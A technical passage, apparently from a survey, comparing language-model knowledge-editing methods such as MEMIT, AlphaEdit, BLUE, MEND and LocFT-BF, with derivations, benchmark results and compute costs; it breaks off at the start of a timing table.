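MEMIT first finds a target for each fact. Let $h_i^L$ be the hidden state at the last token of subject $i$ after the deepest edited layer, $L$. Gradient descent searches for a vector $\delta_i$ that, when added to this state, makes the new object probable, and the target is $z_i = h_i^L + \delta_i$. The search works as in ROME, except that the target is a hidden state, to which all the edited layers can contribute, instead of the output of one feed-forward block. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) lists the usual settings for GPT-J as at most 25 gradient steps and a $\delta_i$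 no longer than 0.75 times the length of the original hidden state.

MEMIT then works through the layers from the shallowest to the deepest. At each layer $l$ it does the following.

1. It runs the model with its current weights and measures the remaining gap $z_i - h_i^L$ for every fact.
2. It divides each gap by the number of layers left, counting the present one: $r_i^l = (z_i - h_i^L)/(L-l+1)$.
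3. It collects the key $k_i^l$ for every subject and computes one weight change for the whole batch.

MEMIT has to collect the keys and measure the gaps again at every layer because a change to layer 4 alters the inputs to layers 5 to 8.

The weight change solves a least-squares problem. Let the columns of $K$ be the new keys and those of $R$ the shares $r_i^l$, and let $K_0$ hold keys to preserve. MEMIT minimises

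$$\lVert \Delta K - R\rVert_F^2 + \lVert \Delta K_0\rVert_F^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $(\Delta K - R)K^{\top} + \Delta K_0K_0^{\top} = 0$, and therefore

$$\Delta = R K^{\top}\left(C_0 + KK^{\top}\right)^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = K_0K_0^{\top} \approx \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[kk^{\top}\right].$$

The number $\lambda$, typically 15,000, sets how much the old keys count against the new ones.

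Where ROME imposes an exact constraint, MEMIT only balances the new values against the old ones, so each layer delivers less than its share. For a single fact, multiplying the update by its key gives

$$\Delta k = \frac{s}{1+s}\, r, \qquad s = k^{\top}C_0^{-1}k .$$

In the two-dimensional example used for ROME, where $s$ was 1.25, MEMIT's formula would move the edited key's value by 1.11 instead of the intended 2. A larger $\lambda$ would reduce this further.

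### A gap shared over five layers

Suppose the gap for one fact has length 10 and MEMIT edits layers 4 to 8. If the edit to each layer produces its full share of the change and later layers pass it on unchanged, each of the five layers contributes 2 and the gap closes. The table compares this with a case in which each edit produces only half the change calculated by the formula.

| Layer | Layers left | Request (full delivery) | Gap left | Request (half delivery) | Gap left |
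|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2.25 | 7.88 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2.63 | 6.56 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.28 | 4.92 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4.92 | 2.46 |

Measuring the gap again after each layer's edit makes the method partly self-correcting, because a shortfall in one layer increases the change assigned to later layers. Layer 8 is the last layer edited, so its shortfall remains. If each layer achieves half of its assigned change, a quarter of the gap remains after five layers, compared with half after editing a single layer.

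### AlphaEdit: keeping changes away from old keys

With MEMIT, a large batch of new facts can outweigh the old keys. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by allowing only weight changes that leave the value of every old key in $K_0$ unchanged. Every row of such a change lies in the null space of $K_0$, which here means the set of row vectors $b$ with $bK_0 = 0$.

To construct such changes, they collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and compute the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^{\top}$. This matrix has the same null space as $K_0$ and is much smaller. The eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero become the columns of a matrix $\hat U$, and $P = \hat U\hat U^{\top}$ projects any weight change onto the null space:

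$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 .$$

The preservation term is then unnecessary, and AlphaEdit minimises

$$\lVert (W+\Delta P)K - V\rVert_F^2 + \lVert \Delta P\rVert_F^2 + \lVert \Delta P K_p\rVert_F^2,$$

where $V$ holds the new values and $K_p$ the keys of facts edited earlier. With $R = V - WK$ the solution is

$$\Delta P = RK^{\top}P\left(K_pK_p^{\top}P + KK^{\top}P + I\right)^{-1}.$$

AlphaEdit still computes one target per fact at the deepest layer and shares the gap in the same way as MEMIT.

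The edited matrix is guaranteed to return exactly its old values for the sampled keys, but not for other keys. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the sample contains only the common key $(1,0)$. The null space is then the second axis, so the change that a permitted edit makes to a key's value depends only on the key's second number. The edit leaves the value for $(1,0)$ unchanged, but it changes the value for the rare key $(0,1)$ as much as the value for the edited key $(1,1)$.

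If the sample contains both keys, the null space contains only the zero vector and no edit is possible. Real models are close to this situation, because ordinary text uses nearly every direction at least a little and eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero. Fang and colleagues therefore count an eigenvalue as zero if it is at most 0.01. The equation $\Delta P K_0 = 0$ then becomes a bound,

$$\lVert \Delta P K_0\rVert_F^2 \le 0.01\, \lVert \Delta P\rVert_F^2,$$

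so the values of preserved keys can drift, and larger updates can make them drift further. Earlier edits have weaker protection still, since the last term in the objective penalises changes to them without ruling any out.

Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit by writing 2,000 CounterFact facts into Llama 3 8B in successive batches of 100. AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9 percent of the edited prompts, compared with 65.7 percent for MEMIT. On prompts about neighbouring subjects, AlphaEdit scored 67.9 percent and MEMIT 51.6 percent. In GPT-J, MEMIT already succeeded on 98.6 percent of the edited prompts, so AlphaEdit's main gain was on neighbouring subjects, where the score rose from 63.6 to 75.5 percent.

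### Are equal shares good targets?

Sharing the gap equally assumes that the vector needed at layer 8 is also right for earlier layers such as layer 4, each of which gets a fifth of it. In *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared each layer's share with a target computed directly for that layer by gradient descent, using 200 CounterFact facts and three models. In one test they left the weights unchanged, added either the share or the target to a single layer's feed-forward output, and measured how much the new object's probability rose. The targets raised it by nearly 1 at every layer, but the shares did so only at the deepest layer. At the other layers the shares raised it by less than 0.7, and at the first edited layer by less than 0.1. When they edited the weights of single layers in Llama 3, efficacy was on average more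 than three times as high with the targets as with the shares, and generalization was more than twice as high.

Part of this difference comes from the design of the test, because MEMIT is not designed for layer 4 to produce the new answer alone, and a fifth of a vector will do less than a whole one. Comparing the vectors' directions is more informative because it ignores their length. Li and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between the value containing the share and the directly computed value fell steadily with distance from the deepest layer. But many different vectors can produce the same answer, so a share can differ from the directly computed value and still be usable.

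They also derived a bound on the resulting error in the weights. Let $R^{*}$ be the exact gap for layer $l$, $R^L$ the gap at the deepest layer, and $Q = K^{\top}(C_0+KK^{\top})^{-1}$. Then

$$\lVert \Delta^{*} - \Delta\rVert_2 \le \left(\lVert R^{*} - R^{L}\rVert_2 + (L-l)\,\lVert R^{L}\rVert_2\right)\lVert Q\rVert_2 .$$

The bound grows with the distance $L-l$, but as Li and colleagues acknowledge, an upper bound can grow while the error does not. The bound is also looser than necessary. The share is $R^L/(L-l+1)$, so the triangle inequality gives a factor of $(L-l)/(L-l+1)$ instead of $L-l$, which for layer 4 is 0.8 instead of 4. Li and colleagues infer from a second version of the bound that errors grow with the number of successive edits. In that version, however, the earlier keys enter $Q$ through an inverse, so adding keys tends to make $Q$ smaller. Their experiments support both claims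 better, since the weight errors they measured grew with batch size and with the number of edits.

Their remedy, BLUE (Boundary Layer UpdatE), edits only the first and last of the layers usually edited and computes a separate target for each. They chose two layers after computing a target for every layer in turn and counting the gradient steps each required. In Llama 3 the first layer took 25 steps and the second 11.1. Those two edits left almost nothing to correct, so the third layer took 0.6 steps and the remaining two took none.

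BLUE improved 86 of 96 scores across four editing methods, three models and two test sets, with an average gain of 35.59 percent. This average includes methods that had almost completely failed without BLUE, such as one that rose from 0.15 to 60.5 percent on ZsRE in GPT-J. BLUE changed little where the original method was already strong. For example, AlphaEdit's success on CounterFact in GPT-J went from 99.75 to 99.77 percent. In Llama 3, BLUE gave MEMIT most of the improvement that AlphaEdit had offered, and a larger improvement for neighbouring subjects. MEMIT's success rose from 65.7 to 99.6 percent, and its neighbourhood score rose from 51.6 to 83.8, compared with 75.2 for AlphaEdit with BLUE. Much of MEMIT's weakness in this test therefore came from its targets rather than from the way it protects old keys.

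### How a share reaches the deepest layer

A vector written at layer 4 has to pass through layers 5 to 8 before it reduces the gap. For small changes, the Jacobian matrix $J$ describes this passage, so a change $\delta$ at layer $l$ arrives at layer $L$ as $J\delta$. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used $J$ to work out when equal sharing succeeds in *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay*. Ideally the share $\delta$ still points along the gap when it arrives, which requires $J\delta = \beta\delta$ with $\beta > 0$. This means $\delta$ has to be an eigenvector of $J$, which the method doesn't guarantee.

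A milder condition is enough for the share to have some component in the right direction. That component is positive if $\delta^{\top}J\delta > 0$, and because

$$\delta^{\top}J\delta = \delta^{\top}\,\frac{J+J^{\top}}{2}\,\delta,$$

this holds for every $\delta$ if the symmetric part of $J$, $(J+J^{\top})/2$, is positive definite. Skip connections help, since they add an identity matrix to $J$. Liu and colleagues argue that well-trained networks usually meet the condition, though nothing guarantees it and it becomes less likely as more layers lie between the edit and its target.

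Even when the condition holds, a large step can do harm. Take

$$J = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -2\\ 2 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{gap} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The symmetric part of $J$ is the identity, which is positive definite. Writing the whole gap, $(1,0)$, produces a change of $(1,2)$ and leaves a gap of $(0,-2)$, twice as long as the original. Writing a fifth of it produces a change of $(0.2,0.4)$ and leaves a gap of length 0.89. Dividing the gap by the number of layers therefore keeps MEMIT's early steps small enough to be safe, but each step closes little of the gap.

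Liu and colleagues measured both effects while writing 2,000 CounterFact facts into Llama 3 8B in one batch. The table shows the gap left after each layer as a fraction of the original gap.

| | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the share and what arrives | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Gap left, equal shares | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
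| Gap left, whole gap requested at each layer | 1.19 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Gap left, only layer 8 edited | – | – | – | – | 0.55 |
| Gap left, forward replay | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

All the cosines are positive, which is consistent with the condition on $J$ but does not prove that the condition holds in every direction. With equal shares, layers 4 and 5 together closed 9 percent of the gap. Requesting the whole gap at layer 4 widened the gap by 19 percent. The gap also widened in the two-dimensional case.

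Their alternative, forward replay, finds the targets in the reverse order. Gradient descent finds a target at the first edited layer, and this target already reflects the effects of all the later layers. The model then runs forward from that target, and its hidden states at layers 5 to 8 become the targets for those layers. This takes hardly more compute than MEMIT, because the extra computation passes through only four layers, and the targets are compatible by construction. BLUE computes its two targets separately, which doubles the compute needed for the search and does not guarantee that the targets are compatible.

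The next table gives results for editing 2,000 facts in one batch. An edit counts as correct only if the model writes the exact new answer in free generation. The last column is the divergence between the model's predictions on unrelated prompts before and after editing (lower is better).

| Test set and method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, layer 8 only | 59.7 | 21.0 | 0.28 |
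| CounterFact, MEMIT | 94.3 | 48.0 | 0.41 |
| CounterFact, BLUE | 96.9 | 60.1 | 0.35 |
| CounterFact, forward replay | 99.8 | 61.0 | 0.34 |
| ZsRE, layer 8 only | 67.2 | 59.0 | 0.71 |
| ZsRE, MEMIT | 82.0 | 72.6 | 0.60 |
| ZsRE, BLUE | 85.6 | 78.2 | 0.18 |
| ZsRE, forward replay | 93.0 | 84.3 | 0.09 |

AlphaEdit was slightly less successful than MEMIT here and caused more divergence (0.63 on CounterFact). Its large advantage in the earlier comparison depended on applying the edits in successive batches.

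### The part that no layer delivers

AlphaEdit also leaves about a third of the gap open after editing five layers. In *DOW-KE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured 0.33 in Llama 3 8B on CounterFact, close to the 0.36 for MEMIT, and separated two causes. The first is the least-squares step, which produced about half the intended change at every layer. The second is that the written vector changes direction on its way to layer 8. The cosine between the vector written and the vector that arrives is multiplied by roughly 0.73 for each layer crossed. That rule gives 0.73, 0.53, 0.39 and 0.28 for layers 7 down to 4, which agrees well with the cosines in the forward-replay study.

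The gap shrank as Chen and colleagues increased the number of edited layers from one to two, three and five, but it did not disappear. They also tried multiplying all the weight changes by a constant. Larger constants improved results for success and paraphrases but worsened them for neighbouring subjects, and smaller constants did the opposite.

Better targets do not make the least-squares step more complete. With forward-replay targets, each layer still made only about half of the requested change. The gap in the table above is only 0.03 because forward replay sets each layer's target to the whole change missing at that layer, whereas MEMIT sets it to a fraction. Halving the missing change at each of five layers leaves $0.5^5 \approx 0.03$.

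DOW-KE does not use targets. The updates in MEMIT and AlphaEdit have the form $\Delta = RB$, where $B$ depends only on keys and determines which inputs an edit responds to, and $R$ contains the vectors it writes. DOW-KE keeps a version of $B$ fixed and replaces $R$ with free parameters $A^l$, one matrix per layer. Gradient descent adjusts all the matrices together while the model runs with the changes in place, so the optimization accounts for whatever is lost between a layer and the final answer. Two projections, one on each side of $A^l$, keep the changes away from the main directions of existing keys and outputs.

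Chen and colleagues wrote 2,000 facts in 20 batches into three models, using two test sets. They scored each method by the harmonic mean of its efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores. DOW-KE scored highest in five of the six combinations of model and test set. For Llama 3 on CounterFact, it scored 90.8, compared with 89.3 for AlphaEdit with BLUE and 84.6 for AlphaEdit alone. The exception was GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, where BLUE scored 89.5 and DOW-KE scored 87.7. A further comparison isolated the effect of direct optimisation, which raised the paraphrase score from 90.1 to 95.6 with neighbourhood scores nearly equal.

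Forward replay did less well with successive batches than with a single batch. It scored 85.0 for Llama 3 on CounterFact but only 34.7 for GPT-2 XL on ZsRE, where BLUE scored 50.0. The developers of a competing method ran these tests, because the original paper has no results for successive batches. Even so, the scores are a reason not to assume that forward replay keeps its single-batch advantage.

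### Editing again until the target is reached

A simpler way to close the gap is to run the procedure again on the edited model. Baghel, Jordan and colleagues (2025) did this with MEMIT in *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*, using 1,000 CounterFact facts per run. They stopped when the new answers were about as probable with the edited weights as with the target states inserted directly. In GPT-2 XL, four rounds raised the share of edited prompts with the new object as the top prediction from 79.0 to 99.7 percent, and the share of paraphrases from 22.0 to 35.7 percent. The score for neighbouring subjects fell from 75.0 to 68.7 percent. The targets hardly improved between rounds, so most of the gain came from repeating the weight updates towards them.

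Repeating MEMIT can damage a model. In Llama 2 7B, a second round cut the success rate from 91.7 to 14.3 percent and raised perplexity on ordinary text from 42 to more than 9,000. In GPT-J, one round succeeded on 99.0 percent of prompts, and a second added only 0.3 percentage points. Baghel and colleagues also tried to limit the damage to neighbouring facts by including one of them in the search for each target, which reduced unwanted changes by up to 6 percentage points.

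### When edits arrive one after another

MEMIT works best when all the facts are available at once, but in practice they usually arrive over time. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues found a way to process facts one by one and still obtain the matrix that a single batch would have produced. Writing $W_j$ for the matrix after $j$ edits and giving old and new keys equal weight, their update is

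$$W_{j+1} = W_j + \left(v_{j+1} - W_jk_{j+1}\right)k_{j+1}^{\top}A_{j+1}^{-1}, \qquad A_{j+1} = A_j + k_{j+1}k_{j+1}^{\top},$$

with $A_0 = K_0K_0^{\top}$. The matrix $A$ accumulates the keys of all earlier edits, so nobody has to store them separately. AlphaEdit already has a similar term. What is new is the subtraction of $W_jk_{j+1}$, the value that the matrix returns now, after all the earlier edits. The key $k_{j+1}$ and the value $v_{j+1}$ come from the original model and stay fixed. Existing methods add a full change on top of whatever earlier edits have left behind.

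Liu and colleagues proved upper bounds on the size of the edited matrix after $t$ edits, which limit how far the weights can drift. The bound grows in proportion to $t$ for methods that ignore earlier edits, grows in proportion to $\log t$ for methods that only protect earlier keys, and stays constant for the new update. The proofs assume that keys and gaps remain bounded, which can fail once a model starts to collapse.

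In their experiments with 10,000 single edits to Llama 3 8B, ordinary MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 edits. With the new update, MEMIT in Qwen3 8B succeeded on 98.8 percent of CounterFact edits after the first 1,000 and 91.3 percent after all 10,000. Paraphrase scores were much lower throughout and fell from 54.4 to 49.0 percent.

The exact match with batch editing holds only for one edited layer, or for several layers with independent targets. When MEMIT shares a gap among layers 4 to 8, changing layer 4 alters the keys and gaps in layers 5 to 8, so the proof, which needs fixed pairs, no longer applies. The update still works well in practice, but an exact match is no longer guaranteed.

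### Sparser targets

Facts in the same batch also compete with each other. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, looked at two rank-one updates, $\Delta_a = r_au_a^{\top}$ and $\Delta_b = r_bu_b^{\top}$, where $r$ is the vector that an edit writes and $u$ depends only on keys. The overlap between the two weight changes is a product of two numbers,

$$\langle \Delta_a, \Delta_b\rangle_F = \left(r_a^{\top}r_b\right)\left(u_a^{\top}u_b\right),$$

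so it vanishes if the edits write in perpendicular directions. Edit $a$ can still change the value stored for $b$ when their keys are similar, but the change is then perpendicular to the one that $b$ needs.

MEMIT searches for each target separately, so the search can't compare $r_a$ with $r_b$. Chen and colleagues concentrate each written vector in fewer dimensions, which makes any two less likely to overlap. They add $\lambda_1\lVert r\rVert_1$, a constant times the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, to the loss MEMIT minimises in each search. This penalty pushes small entries towards zero and leaves large ones nearly unchanged. Across pairs of edits in Qwen2.5 7B, the average size of $r_a^{\top}r_b$ fell from 541 to 251, while the loss on the new answers rose only from 0.0152 to 0.0161.

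With 2,000 CounterFact facts edited in one batch, the penalty raised the share of exact answers to edited prompts from 92.3 to 99.9 percent in Qwen2.5 7B and from 75.0 to 87.6 percent in GPT-2 XL. The gain on paraphrases was small, from 70.4 to 71.7 percent in Qwen2.5. The largest gain was in preserving unrelated predictions, where Qwen2.5's top prediction stayed the same in 70.0 percent of cases, up from 41.9 percent. The penalty combines easily with other methods because it changes only the targets. With AlphaEdit in GPT-2 XL, it raised exact answers from 86.8 to 99.2 percent.

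### What several layers add to one

Editing several layers helps a lot when writing thousands of facts at once. In the comparison on Llama 3, exact answers on CounterFact rose from 59.7 percent with one layer to 94.3 percent with five. A single matrix can still store thousands of facts. If a key has $n$ numbers, a matrix can return chosen values exactly for up to $n$ independent keys, and in GPT-J $n$ is 16,384. But fitting many facts exactly requires large changes to the matrix, which also alter its outputs for other keys. Least squares avoids this by closing only part of the gap between each key's current output and its chosen value, and each additional layer can close more of that gap.

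The five-layer edit had two advantages over the one-layer edit. It changed more matrices, and it wrote to the model five times instead of once. Re-editing with MEMIT shows that further edits can help even when the layers stay the same, so the difference between 59.7 and 94.3 percent overstates what the additional matrices contribute by themselves.

Spreading the edit across several layers helps much less when writing a single fact. ROME's constraint makes the edited layer produce its target output exactly, and changing one matrix was enough for almost every edited prompt. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) compared ROME and MEMIT on GPT-J, writing one fact at a time, and found that MEMIT had a lower success rate but was less likely to ruin the model with a single bad edit.

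Spreading an edit across more layers also does not make it more selective about which question is asked about the subject, because MEMIT still takes each layer's key at the subject, as ROME does. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked MEMIT-edited models about other properties of the same subjects. In 70 to 75 percent of cases, the models ranked the newly written object above the correct answer.

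## Fine-tuning and learned editors, and what each method costs in time and data

ROME and MEMIT first search for a target vector and then solve for the weights that produce it. Gradient methods change the weights directly to make the new answer more probable. They are simpler, but editing papers have mostly used them as weak baselines.

### Fine-tuning one matrix

Constrained fine-tuning trains a single feed-forward matrix on the new fact and limits how far any weight can move:

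$$\min_{W'}\; -\log P_{W'}(o^* \mid p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{i,j}\,\lvert W'_{ij} - W_{ij}\rvert \le \varepsilon .$$

This is the capped fine-tuning that often failed on paraphrases when Meng and colleagues compared it with ROME.

The cap limits each weight separately, which is a poor way to limit the matrix's output. Each output number is a sum $\sum_j W_{ij}k_j$, so the edit can shift it by as much as $\varepsilon\sum_j \lvert k_j\rvert$. In GPT-J this sum has 16,384 terms, and many tiny changes can add up to a large one. The cap also has no equivalent of ROME's $C^{-1}$, which reduces the effect on common keys.

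In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) instead tried penalizing any change in the model's predictions on unrelated text. In GPT-Neo, which has 2.7 billion parameters, the penalty reduced the rise in perplexity from 0.195 to 0.026, but it also reduced the success rate from 55 to 40 percent.

### MEND: a network that corrects the gradient

Their main proposal was MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition), which trains a small network to turn the ordinary gradient into a better edit. MEND relies on the rank-one form of the gradient for a single token, $\delta k^{\top}$, which was also the starting point for the forward pass shift. The gradient has this form because the weight $W_{ij}$ affects only the $i$-th output, through the term $W_{ij}k_j$, so the derivative of the loss with respect to $W_{ij}$ is $\delta_i k_j$.

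The gradient for a text of several tokens is a sum of such rank-one products, one per token. A plain gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the output for another key $k'$ by $-\eta\,(k^{\top}k')\,\delta$, so it affects every key that is not orthogonal to $k$, whether common or rare.

A network that took the whole gradient of a $d\times d$ matrix as input would need $d^2$ input numbers. Even a purely linear network with a rank-one output would have $2d^3$ parameters, or two trillion for $d = 10{,}000$. MEND's network takes only the two factors, joined into one vector $z = (k, \delta)$ of $2d$ numbers, and returns a vector of the same size:

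$$h = z + \sigma\!\left(s_1 \odot (U_1V_1z + b) + o_1\right), \qquad g(z) = h + \sigma\!\left(s_2 \odot U_2V_2h + o_2\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ sets negative numbers to zero, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and the products $U_1V_1$ and $U_2V_2$ are low-rank matrices with few parameters. Matrices of the same shape share one editor network, apart from the vectors $s$ and $o$, which are specific to each layer. MEND splits the output into new factors $\tilde k$ and $\tilde\delta$ and edits the weights in one step:

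$$W' = W - \alpha \sum_{t} \tilde\delta_t\,\tilde k_t^{\top},$$

where $t$ runs over the tokens and $\alpha$ is a learned step size. $U_1$ and $U_2$ start at zero, so an untrained editor passes its input through unchanged and begins close to ordinary fine-tuning. Mitchell and colleagues also rescale the factors, whose sizes can differ by several orders of magnitude. Without rescaling, success at editing a small text-generation model fell from 86 to 2 percent.

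The editor learns from practice edits. At each training step it edits the model with one example, and the loss is then

$$-0.1\,\log P_{W'}(y' \mid x') \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(P_W(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}})\,\|\,P_{W'}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}})\right),$$

where $x'$ is a paraphrase with answer $y'$, and $x_{\text{loc}}$ is a randomly chosen unrelated input. These are the two parts of the general editing objective, but MEND minimises them in advance over tens of thousands of examples. Training changes only the editor and leaves the language model as it was.

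The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the edited inputs and close variants of them. The GPT models had to continue a passage with ten specified tokens, and the T5 models had to answer questions.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with penalty | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 2.7B | 55 | 40 | 81 |
| GPT-J, 6B | 80 | 36 | 88 |
| T5-XL, 2.8B | 58 | 55 | 88 |
| T5-XXL, 11B | 87 | 85 | 89 |

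MEND barely beat fine-tuning on the largest model, but it took one step, while fine-tuning could take up to 100. It also damaged GPT-J less, raising perplexity by 0.031, compared with 0.125 for fine-tuning.

Learned editors are limited by their training data. After an edit that named Opel as the maker of the Astra, a T5 model also gave Opel as the maker of the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf. Mitchell and colleagues attribute such errors to training on random unrelated inputs, which are too easy to keep separate from the edit. MEND also handles many edits poorly. It applies a batch by adding up the separate changes, and in a small question-answering model its success rate fell from 98 percent for one edit to 67 percent for 125. When Ren and colleagues applied edits one after another to Llama 3.1 8B, MEND's scores were zero after ten edits. This is probably because its editor was trained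 to correct the gradients of the original model, not those of an already edited model.

A learned editor's accuracy can depend heavily on its training data. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a later editor, IBKE, which compresses the gradient factors of the whole edit into a short summary and uses it to adjust each token's factors. IBKE was trained on UniEdit, a collection of real facts from 25 fields. In GPT-J, it scored 95.9 percent on UniEdit's test of related questions, compared with 68.0 for MEND and 64.7 for ROME. On CounterFact, whose false facts were unlike its training data, IBKE scored 58.3 percent, compared with 83.8 for ROME. Adding 512 examples from each of three other collections, including CounterFact, to the training data raised IBKE's CounterFact score to 85.3. These scores are generous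 because they count an answer token as correct if it is among the model's top five predictions.

### Why fine-tuning looked weak

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, found that the code behind earlier comparisons trained the model on one fact at a time until it had memorised it, and never returned to earlier facts. They call this depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning, which is breadth-first, goes through the whole set of examples several times, in passes called epochs, and averages the gradient over a small batch at each step.

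They isolated the effect of the order by training on single examples in both cases. With 1,000 ZsRE facts in Llama 3 8B, switching from depth-first to breadth-first training raised success on the edited prompts from 75.3 to 99.7 percent and on paraphrases from 67.2 to 91.8 percent. In Mistral 7B, success on the edited prompts rose from 41.1 to 100 percent. To find out why depth-first training did worse, they split the facts into five groups. After depth-first training, the Llama model answered correctly on 96 percent of the last group but only 51 percent of the first, so later edits had overwritten earlier ones. After five epochs of breadth-first training, it answered correctly on 97 to 99 percent of every group.

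The capped version, as editing studies usually run it, stayed at or near zero with either order. It trains only on the last token of the answer, while the version that improved so much trains on every token.

Even when training passed over the whole set of edits in epochs, updating on one example at a time damaged the model. Its average score on five general benchmarks, covering knowledge, translation, sentiment and arithmetic, fell from 57.3 to 39.3. Larger batches recovered much of this loss but slightly lowered paraphrase scores. Yang and colleagues explain that gradients from single examples vary widely and make the weight updates erratic.

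### Choosing where to tune

Yang and colleagues' own method, LocFT-BF, trains in epochs and batches and tunes only a chosen part of the model. To choose that part, they tested five options in each layer: the whole layer, the attention block, the feed-forward block, and the feed-forward block's up-projection and down-projection. For the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B, this took 160 separate runs of 1,000 edits each. Almost every location gave near-perfect success on the edited prompts, much as ROME had worked at almost every layer. Tuning early layers gave the highest paraphrase scores, with a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25, but tuning later layers best preserved general abilities. They gave priority to general abilities, reasoning that extra training text can improve paraphrase scores. They chose the down-projection of layer 22 in Llama, the down-projection of layer 6 in Qwen2.5 7B, and the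 whole of layer 23 in Mistral.

They then compared methods on 3,000 edits, scoring free generation. These are the results for ZsRE in Llama 3 8B:

| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 57.3 |
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 25.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 54.7 |
| RLEdit, a learned editor for long sequences | 66.7 | 59.4 | 57.4 |
| UltraEdit, direct linear algebra | 34.9 | 22.7 | 55.9 |
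| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 75.8 | 57.0 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 98.5 | 87.6 | 40.4 |

LocFT-BF had the highest success on edited prompts in all nine combinations of model and test set, by an average of 33.7 percentage points. Its paraphrase scores on CounterFact were lower. In Llama, it scored 33.2 percent, compared with 48.5 percent for MEMIT. CounterFact's paraphrase test puts irrelevant text before the edited prompt, and MEMIT's search already includes random prefixes. Training with LocFT-BF on five prefixed copies of each prompt raised its score to 50.9 percent.

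Tuning all the weights severely damaged Llama and Mistral, but tuning them on ZsRE did not damage Qwen, whose benchmark average rose from 58.5 to 59.1. The case for tuning only one part of the weights therefore depends on the model.

LocFT-BF also worked at a much larger scale. After 100,000 ZsRE edits to Qwen2.5 72B, the model gave the new answer to 99.8 percent of edited prompts and 57.6 percent of paraphrases, and its benchmark average fell only from 64.8 to 62.5. Testing every layer of a model this size would have taken too much compute, so the experiments picked a layer based on the best one in the 7B model, using either the same layer number or the same relative depth. Both rules worked with 1,000 edits, though paraphrase scores were below 70 percent, compared with 83.4 percent in the 7B model.

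This comparison calls for caution because LocFT-BF goes over all the edits many times, while sequential methods must write each batch without returning to earlier ones. If facts arrive one at a time, Yang and colleagues suggest adding each to the collection and retraining, or waiting for a small batch to build up. At their measured 0.27 seconds per edit, retraining on 3,000 facts to include one more would take about 13 minutes.

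The other reason is that LocFT-BF was tested on general benchmarks instead of the usual locality test. In the 2022 comparison with ROME, uncapped fine-tuning did badly on neighbouring subjects. A model can keep its arithmetic and translation scores and still wrongly place half of Seattle's landmarks in Paris, so these results do not show that LocFT-BF has solved that problem.

### What an edit needs

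All these methods can work from a single statement of the new fact, but they differ in how much data they add to it and the work they require before the first edit.

| Method | Text per edit | One-time preparation | Passes through the model per edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | The fact with 20 prefixes, and one prompt about the subject | Covariance of 100,000 keys at one layer | Up to 20 forward and backward, plus a forward pass for the key |
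| MEMIT, AlphaEdit | The fact with about five prefixes | Covariance or projection matrix for each edited layer | Up to 25 forward and backward in MEMIT, plus a forward pass per edited layer |
| MEND | The fact | Editor training: under a day on one RTX Titan or A40 GPU | One forward and backward |
| IBKE | The fact | Editor training on up to 207,419 examples: 3–7 days on one or two A6000 GPUs | One forward and backward |
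| LocFT-BF | The fact, optionally with five prefixes | None, or a search for the best location | One forward and backward per epoch |
| Retrieval | The fact | None | None |

A "pass" here may process several prefixed copies of the prompt together, so the number of passes is only a rough measure of computation. LocFT-BF can also take a long time to prepare. At 0.27 seconds per edit, searching 160 locations in Llama would take about 12 hours, plus the time to test each result. Using a late down-projection without searching skips this step, usually with little loss.

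Memory needs also differ. The key covariance for one layer of GPT-J has $16{,}384^2$ entries, about 1.1 gigabytes at four bytes each, so MEMIT's six layers need 6.4 gigabytes. With a feed-forward width of $4d$, the covariance has $16d^2$ entries, compared with about $12d^2$ weights in the layer, and this ratio stays the same as models grow. The time to invert the matrix grows with the cube of its width. Yang and colleagues argue that such matrices make these methods practically infeasible on much larger models, which these figures support only in part. Ren and colleagues ran ROME on a 14-billion-parameter model.

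MEND uses most of its memory to train the editor. Mitchell and colleagues could fit the 11-billion-parameter T5 on a single GPU only by storing numbers at half precision. An earlier method that trains the language model itself to be easy to edit needed too much memory to run on any of the four large models.

### Measured times

The next table gives measured times for Llama 3 and 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters. Weight edits add nothing to the time per query.

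| Method | Seconds per edit | Extra seconds per query | GPU | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 9.90 | 0 | not stated | Yang and colleagues |
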